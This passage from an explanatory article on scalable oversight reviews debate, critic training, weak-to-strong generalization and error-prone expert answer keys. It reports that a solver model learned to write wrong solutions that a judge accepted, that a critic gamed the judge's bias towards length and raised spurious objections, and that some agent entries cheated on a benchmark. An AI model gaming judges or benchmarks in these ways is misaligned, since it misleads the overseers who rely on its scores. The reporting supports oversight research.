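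| Correct answers (%) | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 48 |
| One adviser | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a lone adviser. Persuasiveness helped in debates because the debater with the right answer gained more from it. Human judges were right 94% of the time on the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% sure. That implies they were right about 77% of the time on the rest, so a developer could send the less certain questions to somebody with time to read the story.

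All of this relied on verified quotations. Without them, Khan and colleagues expect that the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even true evidence may mislead, because a debater's framing can steer how the judge interprets it.

Debate helped people less in a newer test without a hidden text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%. Advice from a single adviser brought no improvement. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose more,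 from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both started with most of the answers right, so they had less room to improve than the people did. In panels of similar judges, those who were outnumbered but right gave up their answer more often than those who were outnumbered and wrong corrected theirs. The opposite happened in mixed panels.

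Kenton and colleagues used debate to train two copies of a Gemini model. One solved mathematics problems, and the other wrote critiques arguing that the solutions were wrong. A weaker Gemini model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether to accept each solution. If it accepted a solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when an answer key gave the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap to the answer key.

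The critic also exploited the judge's bias towards length. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A 150-word limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. In a similar experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues cite, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

No people judged these training debates. Irving and colleagues had suggested that people judge some debates and a model learn to predict how they would judge the rest. Occasionally, both would judge the same debate as a check. The amount of human judging needed probably depends on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate, but all four worked less well as the overseen model grew stronger.

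### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critics and debates are meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts. Another approach accepts that the verdicts will contain mistakes and relies on the stronger model to answer correctly despite them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by fine-tuning strong models on labels from much weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors. A strong model may already have learned what it needs in pretraining, in which case the labels only have to show it which task to do.

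They introduced the measure of recovered gap that Ye and Benton later adopted. In their work, the gap runs from the weak supervisor's accuracy to the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these are 60% and 80%, and the strong model reaches 70% after training on the weak supervisor's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The method was weakest at predicting which answers people prefer, as a reward model does. Strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, which matters most for training judges.

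The strong models also copied some of their supervisors' errors, though larger ones copied fewer. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's label. This method relies on the strong model being right when the two disagree. With the largest student and the weakest supervisor, it raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds mathematically that the gains level off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

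AI agents have since found much better methods, at least for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem for five days. On a set of preference labels, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents reached 97%. The agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming. But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained only half a point, within the margin of error.

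Some of the agents' other entries cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one that ignored the weak supervisor and chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually right. Another was supposed to predict whether programs were correct but ran them instead. The researchers noticed and disqualified these entries, and the company concluded that people must inspect the methods as well as the results. Inspecting one method can invalidate thousands of misleading scores, so it is a good use of a person's time.

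A small number of checked labels can also improve a large number of unchecked ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that uses the weak model's internal activity to predict which of the model's labels are correct. Training the strong model only on labels that passed the filter worked almost as well as training it on correct labels. The filter needs training examples with known correct labels, which people could supply.

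### When the human answer is wrong

All these experiments needed correct answers to measure success, but experts' answers contain mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of them for an average of under $3 each.

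Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

If five of the 50 reference answers had stayed wrong, a perfect model would have scored 90%, and a model that repeated the experts' mistakes could have scored higher. The researchers found the errors only because Astra's answers differed from the reference answers. Two weaker models applied published formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. If the expert had made the same mistake, the models' wrong answers would have matched the reference answer and nobody would have rechecked the problem. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared mistakes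 more likely.

When a human and an AI grader disagree, neither should be assumed correct. Astra was wrong on some problems too, and without web search it rejected two solvable ones as impossible. A disagreement is a reason to recheck both answers against something that can settle it, such as a repeated calculation, a test run or the original document. A reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from a person is less likely to favour one side. Rechecking works for physics because someone can redo the calculation. For a question of taste there may be nothing to redo, and it may be more honest to record the disagreement than to force a verdict.

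### Where to spend human effort

Writing a page of principles takes people the least time, because the same page can apply to every answer. Anthropic tested this approach for harmlessness with Constitutional AI, and the rubrics in Ye and Benton's experiment conveyed part of the expert's taste in stories. But principles don't give the judge facts to check an answer against.

People can estimate how often the judge accepts false answers by checking a random sample of the answers it accepts. If a share e of accepted answers are false, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − e)ⁿ. At 50 minutes per answer, reviewers can check 120 answers in a hundred hours. If 2.5% of accepted answers were false, there would be only about a 5% chance that the sample contained none, so finding no false answers suggests that the rate is below 2.5%, provided the reviewers miss nothing. But an audit is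 a slow way to collect corrections, since at a rate of 2.5% reviewers would find only about three errors in those hundred hours.

Reviewers will probably find more errors per hour if they settle disagreements between judges, as the physicists did when Astra contradicted the answer key. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes making this easier by having models reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. But a reviewer who reads only disputed answers never sees the falsehoods that both judges accept.

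Users' corrections cost developers little. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether these corrections could repair individual answers, but not whether they could be used to train a judge. Users correct only what they notice, and someone has to check their corrections before a developer trains on them.

These studies don't compare all four options for the same number of human hours. The closest test is Ye and Benton's, which compared ways to choose answers for comment and found that the judge learned no more from the most disputed answers than from random ones. That is a reason not to spend the whole budget on disputed answers. However the developer splits the budget, it should keep some of the random answers out of the judge's training, because a judge's performance on answers it has learned from is a poor guide to its performance on the rest.
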